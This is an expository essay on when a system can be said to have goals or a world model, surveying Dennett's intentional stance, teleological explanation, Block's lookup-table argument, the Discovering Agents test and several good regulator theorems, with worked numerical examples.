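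The physical stance would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance. That left the *intentional stance*, which treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It seldom singles out one move, but Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so the player can ignore the rest.

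A person can change stances as his task changes. He takes the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program, and the physical stance when flood water gets into its cabinet.

In 1971 Dennett pointed out that the player makes the same predictions whether he talks about the computer's desires or its "goal-specifications". He did not claim that the computer really had beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) goes further, arguing that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, once a goal has passed enough predictive tests, there is nothing more to discover about whether the system really has it.

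This seems to count far too many things as rational agents. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything. We already knew that it would stay put, and we chose the belief and desire to fit.

The thermostat is a harder case for him. Someone who knows little about machines may find it useful to think that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, while an engineer doesn't need the idea. So whether a thing has goals might seem to depend on how clever the observer is.

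### What the Martians miss

Dennett tests this worry with an example based on an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, Martians are so good at physics that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see only particles where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, but they can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance without needing to suppose that anyone wants anything.

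Dennett thinks they would still miss something real. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have dialled with a different finger, or a colleague could have made the call, and the effect on the market would have been the same. A list of particle movements doesn't show that all these events are orders for 500 shares.

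He then imagines a forecasting contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. They hear her say that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and ask for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among many other things, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a crash. The Martian can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

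The Martian could object that he hasn't missed anything, because his physics also applies to cases in which the broker uses another finger or the car takes another road. If he worked through enough of these cases, he would find that they end the same way. This is a fair reply, but the cases never happen, so a perfect prediction of what actually happens doesn't include them. The cyclist's sister has the same problem on a smaller scale, since she was right about Monday but didn't know what her brother would have done without his goal.

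### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say what makes a pattern real. His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, except that a computer has changed some of them at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. According to Dennett, the picture contains a real pattern if a shorter description exists, even if nobody ever finds it. Yudkowsky's rule for attributing goals relies on a similar saving in description length.

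Suppose it takes 50 bits to state the rule about black and white dots. If a share *n* of the dots break the rule at random, an efficient code needs about

900 × (−n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n))

more bits to record which ones they are. The totals are:

| Dots that break the rule | Length of the description |
|---|---|
| 1% | 123 bits |
| 25% | 780 bits |
| 50% | 950 bits |

The stripes are still a real pattern when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but when half are wrong, the picture is pure noise and stating the rule only makes the description longer.

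To apply this to goals, Dennett uses the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that are each either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and all the others are off. Anyone who follows this rule can predict the grid's whole future without error. Yet groups of cells can move across the grid and interact, and an engineer could in principle use them to build a computer that plays chess.

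An observer who realizes that the cells are running a chess program can look for White's best move and predict which groups of cells will appear next, without calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. His prediction may fail if the program plays badly or if stray cells drift into the machine and break it. The example is useful because the observer knows all the physics of this world, so he isn't using the goal to cover a gap in his knowledge.

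The same behaviour can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her well and dismiss their mistakes as noise, but they are wrong on different occasions. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

A forecaster can accept this and use whichever description he finds easier. Someone who wants to know why Ella did something will find it more awkward. Suppose Brown says she ordered lobster to impress her boss, and Jones says she ordered it because she likes it. They disagree about what she would have ordered if she had been eating alone, and that question seems to have an answer even if nobody learns it.

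Dennett rejects the idea that such patterns have no effects. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to passers-by will matter more than the colour of its letters. He thinks anyone who discovers a predictive pattern like this has discovered a cause, because they can change the sign and see the crowd change. So Dennett can agree that the cyclist's sister failed to explain the ride. She had made one correct prediction, but she needed to know how the cyclist's behaviour varied with his goals.

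### Reasons as inner causes

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action. The cyclist is the kind of case he had in mind. The man had a reason that made cycling sensible, but that reason didn't cause him to cycle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes as standard the theory that grew out of Davidson's work. On this theory, an action is intentional if mental states that make sense of it, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. Most of the theory's supporters also think that the agent must have internal states that represent what it believes and wants. For them, successfully predicting an agent's actions from a goal is evidence that it has the goal, but whether it does depends on those internal states.

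"The right way" is hard to define. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought upsets him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire caused him to let go, and he got what he wanted, but he didn't let go in order to get it.

Some philosophers avoid the problem by denying that such explanations are causal. They say a goal explains an action by showing what the agent was trying to do. But they still have to distinguish the goal the cyclist acted on from one he merely had, which Davidson's followers can do by identifying the goal that caused the action.

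Jerry Fodor thought that the beliefs and desires that cause behavior were something like sentences in a language of the brain, and that everyday predictions succeed because they track these sentences despite some noise. Davidson didn't go that far. Dennett says that he and Davidson both look for beliefs in how a person is disposed to behave, and don't expect to find each one as a separate object in the head.

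His argument against Fodor uses the dots again. One computer can produce noisy stripes by printing perfect ones and then spoiling them. Another can start with blurred bands and repeatedly pick three neighbouring dots and give them all the majority colour, which sharpens the edges. The two pictures may look much the same, though the second computer never started from perfect stripes. In the same way, selection can shape an organism until its behaviour fits a rule that is written nowhere inside it, just as a bird's wing suits the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

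In a passage quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett separates the claim that people's behaviour has a real pattern of beliefs and desires from the claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces it, so someone can accept the first and doubt the second. He seems right that forecasters don't need Fodor's sentences. But the man's wish to lose weight explains a ride on some other day only if something about him, even something spread across his whole brain, made him ride when he would otherwise have driven.

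### Friedman's leaves and billiard player

Economists have similarly disputed whether firms really maximize profit. Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. He suggested treating the leaves of a tree as if each one tried to get as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant laws of physics, and could move instantly to any better unoccupied spot. This assumption correctly predicts that the leaves will usually be denser on the sunny side, even though leaves don't try to do anything.

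His other famous example is an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the best paths of the balls and could do the calculations instantly. Nobody thinks he does this, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get nearly the same results by some method.

Friedman defends the assumption about firms similarly, arguing that firms that don't come close to maximizing their returns are unlikely to stay in business. This argument is a causal explanation that doesn't depend on what the owners want. It also suggests when the prediction will fail, such as in the month after a new tax, when firms with unsuitable habits won't have had time to go bankrupt.

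The as-if model gives no such warning. If a gardener cuts off a branch and leaves a sunny gap, the model predicts that the other leaves will move into it straight away. In fact they stay where they are, and the gap fills only when new shoots grow. If the billiard player tries a table with a slower cloth, the model predicts that he will play as well as before, because someone who knew the formulas would only have to put in a new figure for friction. But a player who learned by practice will probably leave his first few shots short. His shots on the old table all fitted the model, so they couldn't have shown that this would happen.

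The philosopher Daniel Hausman made this objection in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), using the example of a second-hand car. If a buyer could try the car on every journey it would ever make, he would have no reason to look at the engine. But he can only take it for a short drive, so he looks at the engine to find out how it might perform later.

Friedman partly anticipated this. He preferred the explanation that leaves grow where they get sunlight, but said he did so because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests, not because its assumptions are more realistic. The gardener's gap is one of those tests. His answer works well when someone has already run the tests, but a forecaster facing a new situation has to decide what to expect before seeing the result.

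### Taylor and Wright on acting for an end

Charles Taylor and Larry Wright both looked for a way behaviour could happen because of an end, even if the agent does not represent that end. Neither thought that a future event could cause a present one.

Charles Taylor, who is not the Taylor who criticized the 1943 paper on purpose, proposed a special form of law in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). If G is the goal and B is a piece of behaviour, the law is:

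If the state of the system and its surroundings is such that B is required for G, then B occurs.

The condition is about the present. Whether the friend has to turn left to reach the airport depends on where the car is and which roads are open. If the police close a bridge, he has to make a different turn, and he does. An observer can test this without knowing anything about the friend's brain.

People don't follow such a law exactly. The friend will miss a required turn if he doesn't know about it, and if two routes are equally good, neither is required. Someone could amend the law to refer to what the friend believes is required, but an observer would then have to find out what he believes. A critic can also point out that a system can respond to what is required only through some present sign of it. A thermostat turns on the heating when its sensor cools, and it would do the same if someone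 put ice on the sensor in a warm room. An engineer who knows about the sensor can explain this, while Taylor's law wrongly predicts that the heating will stay off. Taylor thought it was an empirical question whether the most basic laws of human behaviour have his form.

In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), Wright looked at why the behaviour occurs in the first place. On his account, a system does B for the sake of G if:

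1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The cyclist meets the first condition, since cycling tends to make people lose weight. He doesn't meet the second, because he cycled when his car broke down. A ball that rolls down the side of a bowl also meets only the first. It rolls because of the slope, and it would start to roll in the same way even if a ledge further down would stop it.

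Wright used the same idea to say what a thing is for. X has the function Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. A thermostat's switch is there because someone installed it to control the temperature.

Christopher Boorse found a counterexample to Wright's formula in 1976. A hose supplies chlorine gas to a scientist's machine. The hose breaks, and the gas knocks the scientist out before he can repair it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the release is a result of the break. By Wright's formula, releasing gas is the function of the break, which is absurd. A defender of Wright could require that something selected the feature over alternatives because of its effect. The switch would meet this requirement, since the builder could have left it out or fitted a different one, but the break wouldn't.

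### Natural selection

Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimization process, although nobody plans its results. Forecasters can often use it as they would use a goal. Dennett says that if we found unfamiliar creatures on another planet and had reason to think natural selection had shaped them, we could work out what they needed to survive and predict much of their behaviour from that.

The white animals in Simon's snowy landscape show how this works. Suppose one hare in 1,000 is white and the rest are brown. White hares have a 60% chance of living long enough to breed, because owls find them harder to see, and brown hares have a 50% chance. If all hares that breed have equally many young, and the young have their mother's colour, the ratio of white hares to brown ones grows by a factor of

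0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2

in every generation. After 38 generations, most of the hares are white.

A biologist could make this forecast from the survival rates without mentioning any purpose. But Wright's account still applies. Most hares are white because white coats hid earlier hares from owls. If white coats had made no difference to survival, white hares would have stayed about as rare as they were at the start.

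Taylor's law doesn't apply to the same hares, because needing a white coat does not make one appear. If none of the hares is white to begin with, multiplying the number of white hares by 1.2 still gives zero. The hares stay brown until a mutation happens to produce a white one, and they may die out before then. A forecast based only on the hares' need to be white would have been wrong.

Snowshoe hares in North America are brown in summer and white in winter. They change colour in response to the length of the day, so when the snow comes late, they are white on brown ground. By Wright's account, the change is still for camouflage, because hares have it as a result of the many years in which it hid them. Since that explanation is about past winters, it can be right even in a year when the forecast "they will match the ground" is wrong.

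### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes answering the question by experiment. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. The experimenter changes what the actions lead to, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and sees whether it behaves differently.

Their example is a mouse in the middle one of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intends only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left the rest of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

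0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter can change the ice, the cheese, or both:

| Chance of going the intended way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese should choose right in the first and last cases and left in the other two, once it has had enough trials to learn what has changed. A mouse that always goes right out of habit would make the same choice if the experimenter tried only the first case.

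An experimenter can also use the method to distinguish a goal from a step towards it. If the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever the mouse ends up, it should stop adapting to the ice, because the ice mattered only while the mouse's position affected its chance of getting the cheese. With MacDermott and colleagues' score, an experimenter couldn't always tell whether the friend cared about the arrival time for its own sake or only about the flight. But if the experimenter tells him that the airline will hold the plane for as long as necessary, and he then stops worrying about delays, the arrival time was only a step towards catching the flight.

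If the friend learns that a left turn no longer leads to the airport, he turns right, so he counts as an agent. The hired driver with the printed list still turns left. But the person who wrote the list would have written a different one if he had known about the road, so the driver and the writer together pass the test.

Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat in this way. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching it on in a cold room and makes the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same reasoning suggests that a single snowshoe hare doesn't change colour to suit a warm winter, but selection may change the population over many generations.

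To test whether a pinball has a goal, suppose someone rebuilds the table so that a bounce to the left leads to a different hole. The ball still bounces off the same bumper as it did before. The table's designer might have put the bumper somewhere else if he had known where the bounce would lead, but that shows what the designer wanted, not that the ball has a goal.

Kenton and colleagues also consider a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as a valve would, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices could classify such a rock as an agent, because the comparison is based only on a system's actual behavior.

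The same test helps to distinguish an aim from a side effect. A program that recommends articles may push its users towards extreme opinions, which are easier to predict and so make it easier to get clicks. Some researchers proposed rewarding the program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on how the designers make the model. If they train it on past users, a difference in how those users reacted to the articles would change the clicks it predicts, and the program would learn to make different recommendations. The program is then adapting to how articles change people's opinions, so its influence on those opinions is not just a side effect.

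A negative result is harder to interpret, because the friend who wants to reach the airport will still drive up to the barrier if nobody tells him that the bridge is closed. The result also depends on what the experimenter records. If the experimenter records where the mouse goes but leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. When a robot and a person share exactly the same goal, the procedure counts them as one agent.

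The test requires more information than a forecaster usually has. A passenger's record of ordinary trips can't distinguish the friend from the hired driver, because the roads were always open. For the hired driver, the passenger would also have to ask how the turns on the list were chosen. Kenton and colleagues allow thought experiments as well as real ones, so if he knows that someone wrote the list to get people to the airport, he can work out that a closed road would have led to a different list. He can't work this out from knowing only that the car always arrives.

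## What reliable success shows about the mechanism

The hired driver can follow his printed list from one house to the terminal. With a list for every pair of places in the city, he could take any passenger anywhere without knowing where any street leads. A passenger who saw only that the car always arrived would naturally think the driver knew the city well.

### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) used stored lists of this kind to argue about intelligence. Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Some people concluded that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

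Block imagines programmers who write out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. They might choose the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the conversations that begin with it and types the next sentence from that conversation. After each further sentence from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. It can converse for an hour on any subject, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply.

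He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. In his view, a machine that only looks up other people's answers could not be intelligent, but Martians could be, even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

He also describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at chess at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the reply back to the first board, and continues this way, so both grandmasters face superb play. A spectator at one board would expect Jones to beat any club player, but he can do so only while he has a grandmaster to copy. Someone who watches both boards could detect the copying from his score alone, since a win on one board is a loss on the other and he always gets exactly one point out of two.

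An obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. He considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, with about 100 sentences in an hour. That makes

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing one reply to each thing the judge might say would help, but if half the sentences are the judge's, there are still 10^750 ways for the judge's side to go. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour. But an observer who wants to know what is inside an actual machine can use the objection that Block sets aside. If the machine can talk sensibly for an hour about anything, it isn't reading from a complete list of conversations.

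Someone could also add to the definition that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion in size. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He then describes a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and types whatever the person would type. It needs no list, and a longer conversation only takes more of the same calculation. Block thinks this computer isn't intelligent either, though he admits the case needs some discussion. It is less clear than the first case, since the calculation follows everything that happens in the person's brain. But the example shows that ruling out a list still leaves more than one possible mechanism.

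### How quickly a table grows

Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions, and a trip can start or end at any of them. The hired driver then needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 lists. If each list has forty turns, with three choices at each, it takes about 63 bits. All the lists together take about 8 megabytes, which would fit easily on a phone.

One road map covers all these trips. If four roads meet at every junction, there are 2,000 roads, and each road's two ends and length can be recorded in about 30 bits. The whole map takes about 7.5 kilobytes, a thousandth of the space, but the driver has to work out each route.

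The difference grows much larger if roads can close, because the driver with the lists needs a new set of lists for every combination of closures, while the driver with the map only has to cross off the closed roads.

| Roads that may be closed | Number of lists | Space for the lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| Up to one | 2 billion | 16 gigabytes |
| Up to two | 2 trillion | 16 terabytes |
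| Up to three | 1,300 trillion | 11,000 terabytes |

A passenger can use these numbers without trying every trip. Suppose he picks 300 trips at random and the car arrives every time. If the driver could manage fewer than 99% of the possible trips, the chance of this would be less than

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so the passenger can be fairly sure that the driver can manage at least 99% of them. If three random roads were closed on each trip, a driver who relied on lists would need more than a thousand trillion of them. No car could carry that many, so he must be doing something else. This reasoning fails if the driver knew in advance which trips the passenger would choose, since he would then need only 300 lists.

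Even then, the passenger can't conclude that the driver has a map, because the driver may be getting directions over a radio from someone who has one.

### The good regulator theorem

Two cyberneticians, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that success at control requires a model. In their setting, a regulator takes an action R while the rest of the system is in a state S, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

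H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

The heated room from earlier needs 1,000 watts on a mild day and 2,500 on a cold one to stay at 20°C. If half the days are mild and the heating always gives the right amount, the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. If the heating gives 1,000 watts on one in ten cold days, the room is at 5°C on 5% of all days, and the entropy is about 0.29 bits.

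The proof is short. Suppose that on cold days the heating sometimes gives one amount and sometimes the other, so that the room ends up at different temperatures. It could lower the entropy by choosing more often the amount that leads to the more common temperature. An optimal regulator therefore never varies its action in a given state in a way that changes the outcome. If two actions lead to the same outcome, it can give up one of them and do just as well. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one action for each state, which makes its action a function of the state:

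R = h(S)

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. In the example, the "model" is the rule "1,000 watts on mild days and 2,500 on cold ones". Most people would expect a model of the weather to contain more than that. The function h can even give the same action in every state, and then the regulator contains no information about the system.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex. They still conclude that a brain must form models of its environment so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently. Their proof shows something much weaker, that the best regulator never needs to choose at random. It also measures success by low entropy in the outcome, which may not be success by the owner's standard, since the temperature of a room that is always at 5°C has zero entropy. The proof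 assumes that the action and the state fully determine the outcome. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes that assumption, but its result is still about how the action depends on the state.

A remark elsewhere in the 1970 paper offers a better way to infer mechanism from success. A regulator that learns of a disturbance only through its effect on the outcome can't keep the outcome perfectly constant, because the outcome has to change before the regulator can react. A regulator that reacts before the outcome changes must be getting information about the disturbance in some other way. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow with a thermometer in its brain. When icy air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in its skin have already detected the cold.

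### When a regulator has to remember the world

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the original proof lets the regulator see the system's state S directly, so a regulator that merely copied the state would count as a model of it. He first changes the problem so that the regulator must infer what it can about S from some data X. The simplest optimal regulator then acts the same way whenever two sets of data lead to the same probabilities for S. It behaves as if it calculated those probabilities and then threw the data away, but it might not actually do so, just as the hired driver might not have consulted a map despite making the same turns as someone who had.

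To show that the regulator must contain the probabilities, Wentworth makes the data arrive in two stages. Suppose a taxi driver hears a report every morning on which of three bridges are open, and his first passenger gets in an hour later. If every passenger wants to go to the airport, and only the first bridge matters for that trip, he only has to remember one bit, whether that bridge is open. But if passengers may want to go to any of three places, each across a different bridge, he has to remember all three bits, because he doesn't yet know which one he will need.

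Call the report X, the part that the driver remembers M, and the passenger's destination Y. Wentworth proves that M must contain exactly the information in P(S | X), the probabilities of the different states of the bridges given the report, if:

1. the driver always makes the best decision he can,
2. he hears X first and has to remember what he needs from it until he learns Y,
3. he remembers as little as possible, and
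4. for any two reports that lead to different probabilities, there is some Y for which the best decision is different.

The last condition can require a great many possible destinations and deadlines. Suppose one report means a bridge is 70% likely to be open and another means it is 80% likely. The driver can treat the two reports alike unless a passenger might ask for a trip on which the bridge is worth trying at 80% but not at 70%.

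This M is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, since it contains what the driver needs for questions nobody has asked yet. The third condition is also essential, because a driver who memorized the whole report word for word would make equally good decisions, but he would also remember the newsreader's jokes. Real agents seldom make perfect decisions or use as little memory as possible, so the theorem describes an ideal case. It also doesn't determine the form of M, so the driver could remember the bridges as a picture, three words or a number from 1 to 8.

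### A thermostat with beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator, including those that sense only part of their surroundings. But in this version, the model depends partly on how an observer interprets the regulator.

Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating on at 19°C, turns it off at 21°C and leaves it as it is at 20°C. The goal is to keep the room between 19°C and 21°C. If the room starts at 19°C with the heating on, the same four steps repeat for ever:

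| Heating | Temperature | Temperature a minute later | Heating then |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19°C | 20°C | On |
| On | 20°C | 21°C | Off |
| Off | 21°C | 20°C | Off |
| Off | 20°C | 19°C | On |

An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20°C or 21°C. These beliefs change as they should. If the heating is on, the observer can work out that the next reading will be 20°C or 21°C. At 21°C the heating goes off, and "off" includes 21°C. At 20°C the heating stays on. A perfect reasoner would then be certain of 20°C, while "on" still includes 19°C, but Virgo and colleagues let an agent forget things as long as it never excludes the truth.

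They call a system a good regulator if there is a set of combinations like these four that all satisfy the goal, and the system never leaves the set once inside. They prove that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that are consistent with what it senses and according to which its goal is always met. The proof assumes that time passes in steps and that nothing happens by chance.

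The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one fixed belief to it, roughly that everything is as it should be. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Since every good regulator has a model in this sense, learning that a regulator has a model adds nothing to knowing that it succeeds. An observer learns more by asking how much the beliefs have to change for the system to succeed. The doorstop's belief never changes, and the thermostat has only two beliefs.

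Virgo and colleagues compare their approach to Dennett's intentional stance. Two observers could attribute different goals or beliefs to the same thermostat, although the regularities that make those attributions possible are real.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The thermostat has one goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that if an agent can achieve many different goals on request, an observer can work out how the agent's environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

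The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two possible actions. Each action a in a state s leads to a next state s′ with some probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of these, a choice between alternatives, or a combination of both. For example, someone might ask a maintenance robot either to repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of parts in its longest alternative.

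Richens and colleagues don't require the agent to be perfect. They assume a *regret bound*, a limit on how far it may fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy succeeds)

If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

#### A robot and a stiff door

Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to infer this probability from the robot's choices. He gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. The robot can raise its left arm and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then open it more than k times. The robot has to raise one arm before it starts pushing, so its first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. The observer can then stop watching, change k and give the robot the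 new goal.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Arm that the best policy raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

With 10 pushes, the robot switches arms at k = 7. The observer subtracts a half from k and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. With 1,000 pushes, the estimate would be 0.6995.

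A less reliable robot makes the estimate less precise. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse alternative when its chance is at least half that of the better one. It could then switch at any k from 6 to 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75.

By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the observer gets a complete set of estimated probabilities. With those he could simulate the environment, so Richens and colleagues call them a world model. They prove that the error for any probability P is at most

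√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push adds two to the depth and raising an arm adds one, so a goal with ten pushes has a depth of 21. For the door, with δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.20 with ten pushes, 0.065 with 100 and 0.020 with 1,000. If the agent is nearly perfect, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

The bound applies even to agents that usually fail. A robot with only a tenth of the best policy's chance of success must still contain the door's probability to within 0.01 if it does that well on goals with 21,000 pushes. But an agent can do well without knowing about rare events. A perfect agent with goals of 100 attempts could have an error of 0.003 for an event that happens once in 1,000 attempts, which is three times the event's actual probability.

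This method infers the environment from the agent's behaviour and goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal. The observer already knows the goal because he chose it, so the theorem doesn't help a passenger who wants to find out where his driver is going.

#### Testing the recovery

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the tests.

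| Greatest depth of the goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped at first but made little difference beyond a depth of about 50, probably because the observer can't recover more about the environment than the agent has learned. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the regret bound, but the procedure still worked well if the agents did well on average.

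These agents learned an explicit world model and used it to plan. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is a fair test of whether an observer can recover one from behaviour. It doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model acquire the same information. Richens and colleagues rely on the proof for that claim.

#### Agents that the theorem does not cover

An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. A robot trying to open a door at the next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't learn anything about the size of any single probability from such choices, even if they are perfect. If every action has the same effect, for instance, any choice is perfect, whatever the probabilities are.

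The theorem also doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment, such as a driver who can't see the traffic around the next corner. Richens and colleagues think it is unclear what such an agent would have to learn about the parts it can't see.

The earlier paper *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) is about agents that adapt to changes in their surroundings, not to new goals. As Richens and colleagues summarize it, an agent that can adapt to enough of these changes must have learned what causes what. Adapting to new goals alone doesn't require this. Suppose two lamps in a corridor always come on together. A robot can plan its way to any goal without knowing whether one lamp switches on the other. But if somebody unplugs one lamp, the robot needs to know whether it switches on the other to predict whether the other will still work.

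### From information to structure

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy contains information about the world, but they make clear that this doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. The hired driver is an example. Someone who studied his million lists could draw most of the city, leaving out only the roads that no route uses, even though nobody in the car ever works out a route.

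Other mechanisms fall between the lists and the map. The driver could carry a table that gives only the next road to take for each junction and destination. With four roads at each junction, every entry takes 2 bits.

| What the driver carries | Space | What he does at each junction |
|---|---|---|
| A list for every trip | 8 megabytes | Reads the next turn |
| The next road for every junction and destination | 250 kilobytes | Looks up the junction and the destination |
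| A map | 7.5 kilobytes | Follows the route that he worked out |

If no roads close, all three drivers can make the same trips. The map saves space but takes more thought, so a driver with plenty of space and very little time might do better with the table. A limit on memory therefore favours the map only if working out a route doesn't take too much thought.

None of this shows that the driver has a goal of his own. In the theorem, the agent receives each goal from outside, as the driver does from his passengers. An agent that only goes to one place might not represent that place anywhere, just as the software agent has plans from its programmer but no stored goal.

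In 2024 Alex Altair asked when behaving like an agent implies being built like one, a question he calls the agent structure problem. A full answer would have to cover the goal and the search for actions as well as the world model. The examples above suggest that a theorem of this kind would have to limit the agent's memory, or Block's machine would be a counterexample. It would also have to assume tasks varied enough that a doorstop couldn't do them. Finally, it would need to define search by what happens inside the system, because an observer can attribute beliefs and goals to anything that regulates well.

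The theorems of Wentworth and of Richens and colleagues don't solve this problem, since they concern only the information an agent must contain. A theorem about structure would also have to specify what counts as part of the agent. If the driver gets his directions by radio, the map and the search for a route are both in the office rather than the car.

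## When the prediction carries over to new situations

In a 2021 online discussion of Dennett's intentional stance, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why a goal that predicts what a system does in familiar situations should also predict what it does in new ones. Suppose that having a goal means only that the goal predicts the system's behaviour. An observer who has watched a driver cross a bridge to the airport many times can confirm that the goal of reaching the airport predicted every drive. That gives the observer no reason to expect the goal to predict what the driver does on the first day that the police close the bridge. It would be circular to argue that the driver will find another way because he wants to reach the airport, since on this definition "he wants to reach the airport" just means that the goal predicts what he does.

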